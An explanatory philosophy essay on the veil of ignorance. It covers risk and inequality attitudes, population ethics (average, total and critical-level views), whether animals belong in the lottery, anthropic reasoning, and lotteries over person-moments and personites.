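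Buchak considers only policies whose outcomes are certain. With most real policies, the observer would know neither what will happen nor who she is. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, calls these two kinds of uncertainty worldly and self-locating risk, and argues that facing both creates problems for a cautious observer.

He illustrates this with simple weights. The worse of two equally likely possibilities gets three quarters of the weight. Four equally likely possibilities get 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, from worst to best. The table adapts his examples to Ann and Bob. A coin toss determines the outcome of each policy, and every value uses the cautious weights.

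| Policy | Heads: Ann, Bob | Tails: Ann, Bob | Value to Ann, to Bob | Value of distribution on heads, on tails | Value to observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 38, 26 | 32, 32 | 30 |
| D | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 39, 29 | 29, 39 | 32 |
| E | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 32, 32 | 26, 38 | 30 |
| F | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31, 31 | 31 |
| G | 52, 24 | 52, 24 | 52, 24 | 31, 31 | 31 |

The observer considers four possibilities, because she may be Ann or Bob and the coin may land heads or tails. Under F she gets 24, 24, 52 or 52, a weighted average of 31. Under C she gets 24, 32, 32 or 56, a weighted average of 30, so she prefers F. But by her own standard for judging distributions, C is better than F, by 32 to 31, whether the coin lands heads or tails. She also prefers F to E, although Ann and Bob, who are as cautious as she is, both prefer E.

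She could deal with one kind of risk at a time. If she first values the distribution on heads and the distribution on tails, and then applies her caution to the toss, C is worth 32 and D 31.5, so she chooses C, although Ann and Bob both prefer D. She could instead work out what each policy is worth to Ann and to Bob, and then apply her caution to her uncertainty about who she is. E is then worth 32 and D 31.5, so she chooses E, although D has the better distribution whichever way the coin lands.

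Nebel sees no reason for the observer to prefer either order. He thinks she would consider all four possibilities together, because she cares only about what might happen to her and how likely it is. But this method can go against both the residents' unanimous preferences and her own judgment of every possible outcome.

Harsanyi's observer avoids the conflict because a plain average is the same whatever order she calculates it in. His defenders might therefore take Nebel's result as support for averaging. Nebel rejects Buchak's theory for other reasons, but he doesn't think this result refutes it. He concludes that people who hold theories like hers shouldn't appeal to choices made in ignorance. The problem affects any appeal to such choices that abandons averaging and lets the importance of one outcome, or one person, depend on how good the others are.

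But policies F and G suggest a problem for Harsanyi as well. Under F, the coin determines whether Ann or Bob gets 52. Under G, Ann gets it either way. This is Diamond's example with different numbers. Buchak's observer and Harsanyi's are both indifferent, since each sees the same four possibilities under either policy. Nebel objects that an observer who doesn't know who she is discards information that may matter to justice, including which utilities belong to whom. He quotes Parfit's remark that the veil of ignorance secures impartiality "crudely, like frontal lobotomy".

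Harsanyi, Rawls, Buchak and Stefánsson each give the ignorant chooser different attitudes and so obtain different theories of distribution. Stefánsson, who makes the chooser averse to ambiguity, allows that one might conclude that the argument is too sensitive to subtle modelling choices to settle which theory is right.

### Measuring the two attitudes

Ranking income distributions is mathematically much like ranking gambles, and much of the economics of inequality grew out of this similarity. *Risk and Inequality Perceptions*, a paper from the London School of Economics, warns that people may still think about the two from quite different premises. Several experiments have tested whether people do.

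Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson‐Stenman (2005), in *Are People Inequality‐Averse, or Just Risk‐Averse?*, asked people to choose between imagined societies and between lotteries. They measured caution by relative risk aversion, which is 0 for someone who cares only about average income and rises with caution. The median was between 2 and 3, which is very cautious. At 2, an even chance of £90,000 or £20,000 is worth as much as a guaranteed income of about £33,000, and at 3 only about £28,000. An observer with the median attitude would therefore choose the second tax law, even if it gave Ann and Bob only £35,000 each.

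Carlsson and colleagues also measured how much people would pay to live in a more equal society. Most would pay something, so caution about their own incomes wasn't their only reason for favouring equality. Women and left-wing voters were more averse than others to both risk and inequality. In the working paper behind the article, *Are people inequality averse or just risk averse?*, Johansson-Stenman, Daruvala and Carlsson (2001) used simulations to illustrate that, if people dislike inequality enough, social welfare can fall when someone who is already rich gets richer.

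These results count less against Harsanyi than they may seem to. If Ann dislikes living among people much poorer than herself, the observer takes on that preference when imagining being Ann. An unequal society then has a lower average utility than you would expect from incomes alone. Harsanyi denies that inequality matters any further once the utilities include everything people care about, so a willingness to pay for a more equal society doesn't show that he is wrong.

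In "Is the Veil of Ignorance Only a Concept about Risk?" (2010), Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch compared the two attitudes in a laboratory experiment. Some participants divided money without knowing which share would be theirs. Others made choices with the same risk to themselves but no effect on anyone else. If not knowing one's share mattered only because of the risk, the two groups should have chosen alike. The men did, but the women chose more equal divisions when another person's payment was also at stake. Schildberg-Hörisch concluded that someone who is moderately cautious and also cares about equality could choose as maximin requires without being infinitely averse to risk.

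Older results from the health economist Erik Nord point the same way. Buchak reports that his subjects gave the interests of the worst off roughly five times as much weight as those of the best off when judging distributions of health. Most of them were much less cautious than that about their own health, though Buchak admits that it is complicated to say exactly how cautious, because the experimenters assumed that people maximise expected utility. She thinks her theory explains the difference, since most people will be less cautious than the most cautious reasonable person. Harsanyi's theory explains it less easily, because his observer's concern for the worst off can come only from people's own preferences.

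In "Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good" (2019), Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman tested whether people judge a dilemma differently after considering what they would want to happen if they didn't know which of those affected they would be. They ran seven experiments with 6,261 participants. In one dilemma, the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a man off a footbridge to his death. Participants who had first imagined not knowing their position gave more utilitarian answers to the ordinary version of the dilemma than those who hadn't. The same happened with a medical dilemma, a policy for driverless cars and a real choice between charities. They found that neither practice with probabilities nor simply taking other people's perspectives could explain the effect.

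The experiments suggest that the exercise can change moral judgments even after people know their positions again, but they provide little evidence about attitudes to inequality. On the footbridge, someone with an equal chance of being any of the six has a one in six chance of dying if the man is pushed and a five in six chance if he isn't, so both Harsanyi's observer and Buchak's would want him pushed. An experimenter could distinguish between them only with a choice in which a higher average comes with a worse position for somebody, as in the tax laws.

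### What the choices are evidence of

In *Piercing the Veil of Ignorance*, Kariv and Zame (2008) prove that, under certain assumptions, a person's attitude to her own risks and her preferences between distributions in which she knows her place together determine what she would choose without knowing her place. If they are right, choices made in ignorance may reveal nothing that ordinary choices don't.

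They do this by finding what they call selfish equivalents. Suppose Ann knows her place, and finds £90,000 for herself and £20,000 for Bob as good as £95,000 for herself and nothing for him. If she had the £20,000 and he had the £90,000, she would find this as good as £15,000 for herself alone. An equal £50,000 each is as good for her as £65,000 alone. When she doesn't know her place, the first tax law is therefore like an even chance of £95,000 or £15,000 for herself alone, and the second is like a certain £65,000. She can choose between them as she would between any other gambles with her own money. If she is completely selfish, her choice depends only on her attitude to risk.

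The proof excludes people who are extremely spiteful or altruistic. It also assumes that replacing each possible result of a lottery with one that the chooser likes at least as much never makes the lottery worse. This rules out Diamond's preference. If Ann thinks it equally good for either patient to have the kidney machine, replacing one result with the other can't matter to her, so she must be indifferent between tossing a coin and choosing one patient herself.

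Kariv and Zame argue that Harsanyi and Rawls treat attitudes to risk as matters of taste but hold preferences formed in ignorance to a higher standard of rationality. They argue that if attitudes to risk help determine preferences formed in ignorance, both must be equally arbitrary or equally constrained. They add that people's attitudes to risk and to others vary so much that there is no reason to expect their choices in ignorance to fit any particular theory of justice.

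Harsanyi could accept most of this. He thought rational people satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in their private choices too, so he already applied the same constraints to both kinds of preference. He also had no objection to building moral preferences out of tastes, provided everyone's tastes had equal weight. Kariv and Zame's chooser keeps her own tastes whichever income she gets, so she resembles Vickrey's observer more than Harsanyi's. The charge of arbitrariness is more serious for Vickrey, because his observer's own attitude to risk determines the ranking for everybody.

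Laboratory choices are an uncertain guide to what Harsanyi's observer would prefer, because participants know who they are and keep their own attitude to risk, even though they may not know which payment they will get. Their choices can show whether people who are cautious for themselves also favour equality for others, and whether one attitude explains the other. But this evidence can't establish that an equal chance of being anyone is the right test of a distribution, because someone can accept every finding about how people respond to the test and still reject it.

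Laboratory choices also differ from the case that worried Rawls and Diamond. When an experimenter assigns payments at random, the participant who gets the smaller one had a real chance of getting the larger one, which is what Diamond wanted for Bob. Even if she accepts the result as fair, it doesn't follow that Bob should accept an income that wasn't assigned by lottery.

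## Who is included in the lottery

Ann and Bob have existed in every state the observer has compared so far. But policies on housing, health or the climate affect how many people will ever live and who they will be. Harsanyi's proof assumes a fixed number of people, so it doesn't settle how to rank such policies.

Suppose only Ann exists in world P, with a utility of 10. World Q is the same except that Bob exists too, with a utility of 6. If the observer has an equal chance of being each person who exists, she is sure to be Ann in P and gets 10. In Q she has an even chance of getting 10 or 6, an expected utility of 8, so she prefers P.

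Now let the lottery cover both possible people, whether or not they exist. In P the observer has an even chance of being Ann and an even chance of being Bob, who never lives, so she has to put a value on never living. If she values it at 0, P is worth 5 and she prefers Q. If she values it at 7, P is worth 8.5 and she prefers P again. The worlds are the same throughout, and only the list of people and the value of non-existence have changed. Each lottery matches a view about how to rank populations of different sizes:

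| Lottery | Observer's values for P and Q | Matching view | That view's scores for P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who exist | 10 and 8 | Average | 10 and 8 |
| Both possible people, non-existence worth 0 | 5 and 8 | Total | 10 and 16 |
| Both possible people, non-existence worth 7 | 8.5 and 8 | Critical-level | 3 and 2 |

*Population Ethics* explains that, on the total view, happy people are good, and more of a good thing makes an outcome better if all else is equal. On the critical-level view, each life adds its utility minus a fixed critical level. If that level is 7, Ann's life, with a utility of 10, adds 3, and Bob's, with a utility of 6, subtracts 1, even though his life may be well worth living.

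### Average, total and critical-level views

The lottery over both possible people leads to the total view because it has the same number of places in each world, and dividing the totals, 10 and 16, by 2 doesn't change their order. Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, does the same for any number of people. He lists everyone who could ever live, treats non-existence as one of the things that can happen to a person, and gives it a utility of 0. If the list also includes Carol, who exists in neither world, P is worth 10/3 and Q is worth 16/3, so Q is still better.

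Harsanyi favoured the average view. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) report in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* that he defended it in correspondence with the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, and apparently didn't think his aggregation theorem could cover changing populations. Rawls also thought choice in ignorance would lead to the average view, though he rejected that view.

Self-locating uncertainty gives some support to this reading. Someone who doesn't know who she is still knows that she exists. Every centred world has a marked individual, so no centred world represents "I never existed". The observer can wonder whether she is Ann or Bob in Q, but in P she can only be Ann. To include merely possible people, she would have to face something more like a chance of being born.

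In *The Multiverse and the Veil*, Thomas avoids this problem by describing the observer as a guardian angel who wants what is best for someone called Bill but doesn't know whether Bill is Ann or Bob. The angel could also consider the possibility that Bill will never live. But the angel's concern is for Bill, so the preference is no longer selfish.

The average view has unwelcome results. Suppose one person exists, in agony, with a utility of −100. Creating a second person with a utility of −90 raises the average to −95, so on this view it is an improvement. The view also makes the value of having a child depend on people the child will never affect. A child with a utility of 6 raises the average if it was 5 and lowers it if it was 7. If the average includes everyone who has ever lived, whether having a child is good could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which Derek Parfit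 thought obviously irrelevant.

The usual objection to the total view, also from Parfit, is that it implies what he called the repugnant conclusion. As *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions without Dropping Standard* (2025) explains, this is the conclusion that however well off a population is, some huge population of people with only a little well-being would be better. For example, 1,000 people with a utility of 10 have a total of 10,000, while 20,000 people with a utility of 1 have a total of 20,000. An observer who might be any of 20,000 possible people has a 5 per cent chance of an excellent life in the first world and a 95 per cent chance of no life. If she values non-existence at 0, the first world is worth 0.5 to her, so she prefers the second, where she is certain of a life worth 1.

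The choice may seem less repugnant when described as a gamble. Hammond suggests that the conclusion also loses some of its force if one counts parents' preferences about having children, and especially their reproductive freedom. Parfit came to favour a view on which every life worth living adds some value, but enough excellent lives are better than any number of barely good ones. On this view, the observer would have to prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of an excellent life, with no life otherwise, to a barely good life. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, uses similarly tiny probabilities to argue against Parfit, and notes that such views break one of the standard axioms of decision theory, in this case continuity.

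A critical level of 7 avoids the repugnant conclusion, since adding lives with a utility of 1 makes a world worse. But it also implies that creating one person with a utility of −1, which subtracts 8, is better than creating ten people with a utility of 6 each, which subtracts 10 in total. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called results of this kind the sadistic conclusion. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions without Dropping Standard* examines whether a ranking can avoid both conclusions and still meet conditions such as impartiality and continuity, but takes no position on whether it should.

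### A chance of never living

Each view depends on an answer to what Thomas calls "the risky existential question": how much is a chance of non-existence worth to an individual? The observer can assign a numerical value to non-existence, which leads to the total view or a critical-level view.

She can instead value a prospect by what it would be worth if she lived. P is then worth 10, and she arrives at the average view even though her list includes people who never exist. McCarthy and colleagues think Harsanyi probably held this view of prospects. Finally, she can refuse to compare prospects that give her different chances of living. Then she can't rank P and Q, or any other two policies with different expected numbers of people.

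*Population Ethics under Risk* points out that philosophers have mostly compared populations as if everyone knew who would exist. When the population is uncertain, the average view has several versions. Suppose that if a fair coin lands heads, only Ann will exist, with a utility of 0, and if it lands tails, Ann and Bob will both exist, with 12 each. One version takes the expected average, which is 6, because the average is 0 on heads and 12 on tails. Another divides the expected total, 12, by the expected number of people, 1.5, which gives 8.

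The two methods can disagree about whether the toss is better than a single person with a certain 7, since the expected average is 6 and the expected total divided by the expected population is 8. The flaw in the expected average is that it can change even when nobody's prospects do. Suppose Bob exists on heads instead of tails, still with 12, while Ann still gets 0 on heads and 12 on tails. Ann still has an even chance of 0 or 12, and Bob still has an even chance of a life at 12 or no life. The expected average nevertheless rises from 6 to 9, while the expected total divided by the expected population stays at 8. Thomas dislikes the average view in any form, but he shows that his principles for choosing under uncertainty imply the version that divides the expected total by the expected population.

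The expected average utility can even fall when someone's prospects improve and nobody's get worse. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) includes an example with two states, which we can take to be equally likely. Ann exists only in the first, with a utility of 1, and Bob exists in both. One policy gives Bob 1 in the first state and 7 in the second, while another gives him 9 in the first and 1 in the second. The second policy gives Bob better prospects and makes no difference to Ann. But the expected average is 4 under the first policy and 3 under the second, because Bob gets the 9 in the state where it is averaged with Ann's 1.

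### Deriving the veil from Pareto and impartiality

McCarthy and colleagues prove a theorem that replaces the observer's ignorance with conditions on the ranking of worlds, and it also covers people who may never live. They start with a ranking of prospects for a single person. Three conditions then connect it to the ranking of gambles over whole worlds:

- Anteriority: two gambles are equally good if each person has the same prospects in both.
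- Reduction to Prospects: if everyone is sure to share the same fate, society ranks gambles as a single person would rank the prospects they offer.
- Two-Stage Anonymity: swapping people's places in one branch of a gamble makes it neither better nor worse.

By Two-Stage Anonymity, world P is as good as tossing a coin to decide which of Ann and Bob will live, with a utility of 10. By Anteriority, this toss is as good as another in which both live at 10 on heads and neither lives on tails, since both tosses give each person an even chance of a life at 10 or no life. In the second toss, Ann and Bob share the same fate, so by Reduction to Prospects, society should value P as a single person would value an even chance of a life at 10 or no life. The same steps turn Q into an even chance of a life at 10 or one at 6.

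These are the gambles that Harsanyi's observer would face if her list included both people. However, nobody in the derivation is unsure who they are, and no step uses the axioms of expected utility. McCarthy and colleagues don't accept the veil of ignorance as a basic principle, but they think the theorem vindicates one version of it.

Each step can be challenged. Diamond holds that tossing a coin for a kidney machine is better than simply giving it to Ann, and anyone who agrees will reject Two-Stage Anonymity. This objection is weaker when the coin decides who will exist, because whoever loses the toss never exists and so has no complaint.

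The theorem needs a further condition because the list can have any length. If the list includes Carol, P becomes a one-third chance of a life at 10 and a two-thirds chance of no life, while Q becomes a one-third chance each of a life at 10, a life at 6 and no life. For the ranking to stay the same, adding an equal chance of non-existence to two prospects must never change which is better. McCarthy and colleagues call this condition Omega Independence. They prove that a ranking of worlds can meet their three conditions exactly when the ranking of prospects meets this one.

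All of this is compatible with the total view, with critical-level views and with the average view that divides the expected total by the expected population. A strong Pareto principle narrows the choice. McCarthy and colleagues show that, together with Two-Stage Anonymity, it implies a ranking by expected total utility, apart from a technical qualification. Their principle also covers people whose prospects can't be compared.

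The average view conflicts with this Pareto principle. Suppose that under one policy Ann is certain to have a life at 10 and Bob a life at 2, for an average of 6. Under another, Ann has an even chance of a life at 11 or no life, and Bob is certain to have a life at 3. If we value prospects by what they are worth to someone who lives, both people are better off under the second policy. But dividing its expected total of 8.5 by its expected population of 1.5 gives an average of only about 5.7. This way of valuing prospects may be mistaken, since it seems odd that an even chance of never living could be better for Ann than the certainty of a slightly worse life. But that would also count against the average view, which follows from valuing prospects this way.

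Pareto and impartiality therefore support a sum, but they don't determine the value of non-existence, so they don't settle whether P or Q is better.

### Whether non-existence can have a value for anyone

The figures of 0 and 7 both assume that Bob's life can be better or worse for him than never living. Broome denies this. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) cites his view that no life, however good or bad, is better for a person than non-existence, worse than it or exactly as good. He argues that if living were better for Bob, then not living would be worse for him, but Bob does not exist in world P, so nothing there can be worse for him.

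Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz have replied that the comparison can hold in Q, where Bob exists, without holding in P. Many people also think that someone who suffers terribly all her life would have been better off never being born. Broome's supporters can say that such a life is very bad for her without being worse for her than never being born.

The same people may still say that a world containing only one person in agony is worse than an empty world. McCarthy and colleagues take no side on whether it is also worse for that person. Their theorem only requires the ranking of prospects to match the ranking of worlds in which at most one person lives. This saves the theorem, but the selfish observer loses much of her role. The 0 or the 7 now represents a moral judgment about adding a person to an empty world instead of what she wants for herself, and she can't derive that judgment from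 not knowing who she is.

*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* derives the total view without comparing anyone's life with non-existence. Its central axiom, like the example about Bob's 9, applies only to the prospects of people who are certain to exist.

Harsanyi can't get the value from Bob's preferences either. Acceptance requires the observer to rank states as Bob does, but Bob has no preferences in a world where he never lives. Even if he is glad to be alive in Q, that doesn't settle how many units of utility separate his life from no life. The observer has to choose the number, and observers may disagree about how good it is to be Bob. That disagreement cancelled out when everyone existed in every state, but now it can affect the ranking. One observer might add 5 to Bob's utilities because she would love to be Bob. With non-existence at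 7, Q is then worth 10.5 to her, and she prefers it to P. So when the population can change, observers must agree about both how good it is to be each person and how large each person's gains are.

An observer who thinks that life and non-existence are incomparable has a different problem. Suppose she also thinks that a world is never better or worse than one with a different number of people. She compares two coin tosses. In the first, only Ann lives on heads and only Bob lives on tails, each at welfare level 10. In the second, both live at level 11 on heads and neither lives on tails. The second seems better, because each person has an even chance of living under both tosses and a better life under the second. But the second toss results in either two people or none, and on her view neither outcome is better than a world with one person.

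Tarsney and colleagues use examples with this structure to argue against incomparability in general, because it conflicts with the combination of two plausible principles. The first is that one gamble can't be better than another if none of its outcomes is better than any of the other's. The second is that a gamble is better if it improves some people's prospects, worsens nobody's and leaves everyone's chance of existing the same. They think believers in incomparability would most naturally give up the first principle. That seems reasonable here, since the second toss is better for Ann and Bob by any measure that applies to them.

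Many people who accept incomparability are attracted by Jan Narveson's slogan, which Thomas quotes: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". This neutrality is hard to limit to happy lives. If a chance of living is never better or worse than no chance, the observer has no objection to creating someone who will live in agony. Thomas explores several ways to combine this neutrality with the veil and finds all of them problematic.

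Who is included matters most for the distant future. In an example from Thomas, 10²⁰ people will live in the future if humanity survives, so reducing the chance of extinction by one in a billion adds 100 billion expected lives. On the total view, this could be worth ten times the well-being of everyone alive today. An observer who values prospects only on the assumption that she will exist would give the extra lives no weight in themselves and would consider only whether they raised average well-being.

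### Whether animals belong on the list

So far, everyone on the list has been human. Ng (1990) explicitly leaves aside the question of whether the individuals in a utilitarian sum include animals. Including them can change the observer's ranking. Suppose cheaper cages for eight hens would raise Ann's and Bob's utility by 2 units each and reduce each hen's utility by 1. If only people are on the list, the observer expects to gain 2. If the hens are on it too, she has an 80 per cent chance of being a hen and expects to lose 0.4.

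Sidgwick thought that utilitarians should count every being that can feel pleasure or pain, and the thought experiment seems to support him. A selfish chooser who might be a hen has a reason to care about the hen's cage, even if the hen understands little about it. Rawls, however, based equal justice on the capacity for a sense of justice and a conception of one's own good, and he left animals outside his theory. The philosopher Mark Rowlands uses Rawls's own reasoning to argue against this limit. He argues that people deserve their intelligence no more than the wealth they were born into, so if the choosers must ignore their wealth, they should also ignore whether they can reason.

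An observer who is simply uncertain about which individual she is could not be a hen, because no hen wonders who she is. This is one argument for leaving animals out of the lottery. But it would also exclude newborn babies and people with severe dementia, whom hardly anyone would leave out. If we include them, we can't use the observer's ability to reason as the test for who else belongs. She would have to set that ability aside, as she sets aside her taste for opera. The problem doesn't arise if an angel chooses on Bill's behalf, because Bill doesn't have to reason and so could be a baby or a hen.

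Harsanyi's premises raise a more serious difficulty, because Acceptance requires the observer to adopt each individual's preferences between gambles. Researchers can measure how heavy a door a hen will push to reach a nest, but this is far from a complete ranking of gambles over ways her life could go. If utilities come only from such rankings, beings that can't form them have no utilities to average, which would again exclude babies. Including babies requires a measure of welfare that doesn't depend on their choices, such as how they feel, and the same measure would admit hens. A theory on which only sophisticated preferences count can include babies without hens by counting the preferences babies will later have, but this would give less reason to include people who will never form any.

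One argument against using sentience as the test for inclusion is that insects vastly outnumber people. If insects can feel anything, and every insect and person has an equal chance, the observer is almost certain to be an insect. Human interests would then have hardly any weight, unless an insect has far less at stake than a person. Some will take this as a reason to reject the test, but it could equally be a reason to think carefully about how much insects can gain or lose, since any interests they have are real however many insects there are.

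The average view creates a separate problem, because beings that a choice doesn't affect can still change the result. Suppose eight hens, each with a utility of 1, live in both P and Q. The average is then 18/9, or 2, in P and 24/10, or 2.4, in Q. P ranks higher on the average view when only people count, but Q ranks higher once the hens are included, even though they are equally well off in both worlds. Including the hens doesn't change the comparison on a critical-level view or on the total view, where Q is better by 6 either way. So someone who holds the average view has to decide whether hens count even when ranking worlds that don't differ for hens.

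### Random observers in anthropic reasoning

Philosophers face a similar choice in anthropic reasoning, the study of what a person can infer from her own existence. In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Nick Bostrom discusses two rules. Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of her reference class, the set of beings she might have turned out to be. Under the self-indication assumption, her existence is also a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number.

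Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates only Ann if it lands heads, but both Ann and Bob if it lands tails. Each person wakes in an identical room without knowing the result or their own name. The self-sampling assumption leaves the chance of tails at one half, while the self-indication assumption raises it to two thirds because tails produces twice as many people.

The self-sampling assumption resembles the average view, since both take one world at a time and divide the chances among the people who exist in it. The self-indication assumption resembles the total view, since both count possible people. Suppose there are two possible people, and one of them, Bob, exists only if a fair coin lands tails. Two people and two outcomes make four equally likely places, and Bob's place on heads is empty. Someone who finds that she exists can rule out the empty place. Two of the remaining three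 places are on tails, so her probability of tails is 2/3.

The resemblance ends when she calculates the value of her prospects. Suppose again that Ann gets 0 on heads, and that Ann and Bob each get 12 on tails. Under the self-sampling assumption, a selfish person in one of the rooms expects 6, which equals the expected average. Under the self-indication assumption she expects 8, which is the expected total divided by the expected population. So the self-indication assumption leads her to the better version of the average view. To get the total view, she would have to include the empty place in the calculation with a value of 0, but someone who already knows that she exists has no selfish reason to do that.

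The reference class raises the same problem as the list of beings in the lottery. Suppose eight hens are alive however the coin lands, and the class includes them. A random member of the class has one chance in nine of being human on heads and one in five on tails. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person who notices that she is human should therefore raise her credence in tails from 50 to about 64 per cent. Under the self-indication assumption, her credence in tails should be two thirds whether or not the class includes the hens. Similarly, including the hens in the lottery reversed the average view's ranking of P and Q but did not change the total view's.

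But the two anthropic rules are about what a person should believe, given her evidence. The coin has landed one way or the other, and a person who bets on it can win or lose. Supporters of each rule can appeal to what would happen over many tosses. Half the tosses would land tails, but two thirds of the people who wake up would do so after tails.

Harsanyi's thought experiment assumes the observer's equal chances rather than inferring them from evidence, so it doesn't require Ann, who knows she is Ann, to believe she may be a hen. If leaving hens out of the lottery is a mistake, it is therefore a moral one, not a mistake about the evidence. We can't correct it by calculating the observer's chances, because those chances depend on who is already included.

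## Persons or moments of persons

Even after listing the beings in the lottery, we must decide how finely to divide them. A centred world specifies a time as well as an individual, but the observer has so far ignored the time because she was comparing whole lives. If she considers the time, she may not know whether she is a child or a pensioner, as well as whether she is Ann or Bob. Her possibilities are then person-moments, each of which is a person during a short stretch of their life.

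In a lottery over lives, the observer has an equal chance of being each person and receives that person's welfare over a whole lifetime. If the lottery is over moments instead, she has an equal chance of being each person-moment and receives only the welfare of that moment.

Suppose that in state X Ann lives for 80 years and Bob for 20, and each year is worth 5. In state Y they both live for 40 years, and each year is worth 6. If a moment lasts a year, the two lotteries disagree:

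| State | Lifetime welfare: Ann, Bob | Average per life | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 400, 100 | 250 | 5 |
| Y | 240, 240 | 240 | 6 |

Both lotteries use the same totals, 500 in X and 480 in Y. The lottery over lives divides each total by the number of people, 2 in both states. The lottery over years divides it by the number of years, 100 in X and 80 in Y. If both states had the same number of people and the same number of years, and lifetime welfare were the sum of welfare at each moment, both lotteries would rank the states by their totals. For example, if Ann lived for only 60 years in X, each state would contain 80 years, and Y would have the higher average in both lotteries, by 240 to 200 per life and 6 to 5 per year.

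The lottery over years doesn't account for how long anybody lives. Suppose Bob could have one more year in Y, worth 5. This would be good for him and wouldn't affect Ann, but the average year would fall from 6 to about 5.99, so the observer would rather he died at 40. The average view has the same problem with extra people. The observer could avoid the problem by listing every year that anyone might live and valuing an unlived year at 0, but she would then be comparing totals again and would prefer X.

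The result also depends on whether the prize in the lottery is a single year or a whole life. Someone who has forgotten the date may still care about her past and future. Suppose the observer is equally likely to be in any year of X, but cares about the whole life that includes that year. She has an 80 per cent chance of Ann's 400 and a 20 per cent chance of Bob's 100, so X is worth 340 to her and Y is worth 240. The length of Ann's life now counts twice, because a longer life contains more welfare and the observer is more likely to be living it. The lottery over years gives 5 for X and 6 for Y only if she cares about nothing outside the year she is in.

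### Why identity over time might not matter

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) gives a reason to take moments of persons seriously. Parfit holds that most people are wrong about what makes them the same person over time, and that learning the truth should change their views about morality and rationality. On his view, a person's existence consists in a brain, a body and a series of connected thoughts and experiences. No further fact, such as a soul, makes all of these hers. Philosophers call this view reductionism about persons.

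Parfit imagines surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. They can't both be him, since there are two of them, and nothing makes one of them him rather than the other. Yet each is connected to him as he ordinarily is to his future self, so he thinks the operation would be about as good for him as surviving. He concludes that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character, rather than identity. Much of this connection is a matter of degree, and Ann at 80 may have little of it with Ann at ten.

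If Parfit is right, making Ann suffer at ten so that she benefits at 80 is a little like making one person suffer for another. He considers two ways this might affect principles of fairness. The principles might apply within lives as well as between them, which would favour dividing lives into smaller units. Or, because the boundaries between people are less deep than they seem, the principles might have less weight everywhere, which would favour utilitarians. Neither change requires the units to be moments. Ann at 40 and Ann at 41 are very closely connected, so Parfit's view suggests that the parts of a life shade into each other rather than being separate beings.

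### Not knowing which experience one is

The observer might not even know which single second of experience is hers. This could affect how she weighs one great harm against many small benefits. In the dialogue *Defending One-Dimensional Ethics*, one speaker would rather remove somebody's one-in-100-million risk of dying in the prime of life than give anyone a day at the beach. The other speaker asks what he would do if the person at risk preferred a few hours at the beach.

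People often accept small risks for small pleasures, such as a one-in-100-million risk of death for some time at the beach. If 100 million people each take that risk, about one of them will die. In a lottery over lives, the observer would favour letting them take it if the time at the beach is worth more to each than one 100-millionth of what the victim loses.

We can put the harm into experiences by replacing the death with an hour of despair, and compare the beach with a day neither pleasant nor unpleasant. One in 100 million beach days includes the hour of despair. An observer who might be any second of these days has one chance in 2.4 billion of being in despair. If a second at the beach is worth 1 and a second of despair is worth −1,000, the average is still almost exactly 1, against 0 for the neutral days. So an observer who averages will choose the beach whether she thinks about lives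 or seconds.

However, imagining single seconds may make people less willing to average. Someone who risked despair for the beach may regard the despair as bad luck in a life that is good overall. A being that existed only during the despair would have no good days to set against it and would never have accepted the risk, so its complaint would be like that of Scanlon's Losers. Some people conclude that no number of pleasant seconds can outweigh extreme suffering. They can still prefer a smaller chance of despair to a larger one, but if they refuse every chance of it, however small, for the beach, they break the continuity axiom and Harsanyi's derivation fails. People can hold this view about whole lives too, so a lottery over seconds may help persuade them of it but doesn't imply it.

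### Beings that share part of a life

The philosopher Mark Johnston makes a similar complaint against perdurantism, the theory that people extend through time much as they extend through space. On this theory, Ann is made up of stages as well as arms and legs. Perdurantists usually hold that any collection of things makes up a further thing. If so, all of Ann's stages except those in her last hour make up something that is exactly like Ann but ends an hour earlier. Philosophers call such things personites.

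Johnston considers spending months learning Hungarian before a three-month stay in Budapest. He would hate the lessons, but expects the trip to be worth it. A personite that ends just before the trip would sit through all the lessons but miss the trip, and it never gave informed consent. If personites matter as much as people, it seems wrong for anyone to study, diet or put up with a dull job for later benefits.

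Longenecker, in *Perdurantism, Fecklessness and the Veil of Ignorance*, replies that Johnston can't know whether he is the person or one of the personites, because they share one mind and have the same evidence. Longenecker compares them to three people planning to row to a pleasant island, who know that two of them will die of natural causes on the way but not which two. If all three still take the gamble, he thinks that none of them has used the others and that the survivor owes the other two no compensation.

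Longenecker's chooser knows which moment she is in, but not which past and future stages go with it, and this changes what is prudent for her. Some personites do not exist during the lessons but exist again in Budapest, so studying could benefit her. Others combine Ann's stages until today with Bob's from tomorrow, or with somebody's stages thousands of years from now. A selfish chooser who may be one of these has reason to care about Bob and distant generations, which Longenecker considers a point in favour of perdurantism.

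But the same theory allows collections that continue as a rock or as dust in space. There are far more of these, so the chooser should expect to have hardly any future experiences. Longenecker accepts that this might make the chooser apathetic, but thinks it needn't. The chooser could work towards a universe full of flourishing people, which would raise her chance of being conscious again. This is a weak incentive, since one person can hardly change the proportion of the universe that is conscious. Enjoying the present is no safer, because even a quick decision to enjoy it benefits only slightly later stages. The theory also doesn't give the chooser an equal chance of being each person, as Harsanyi's does. If time is continuous, there are infinitely many personites, and Longenecker only sketches a way to compare the sizes of different groups of them.

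### Lives as wholes

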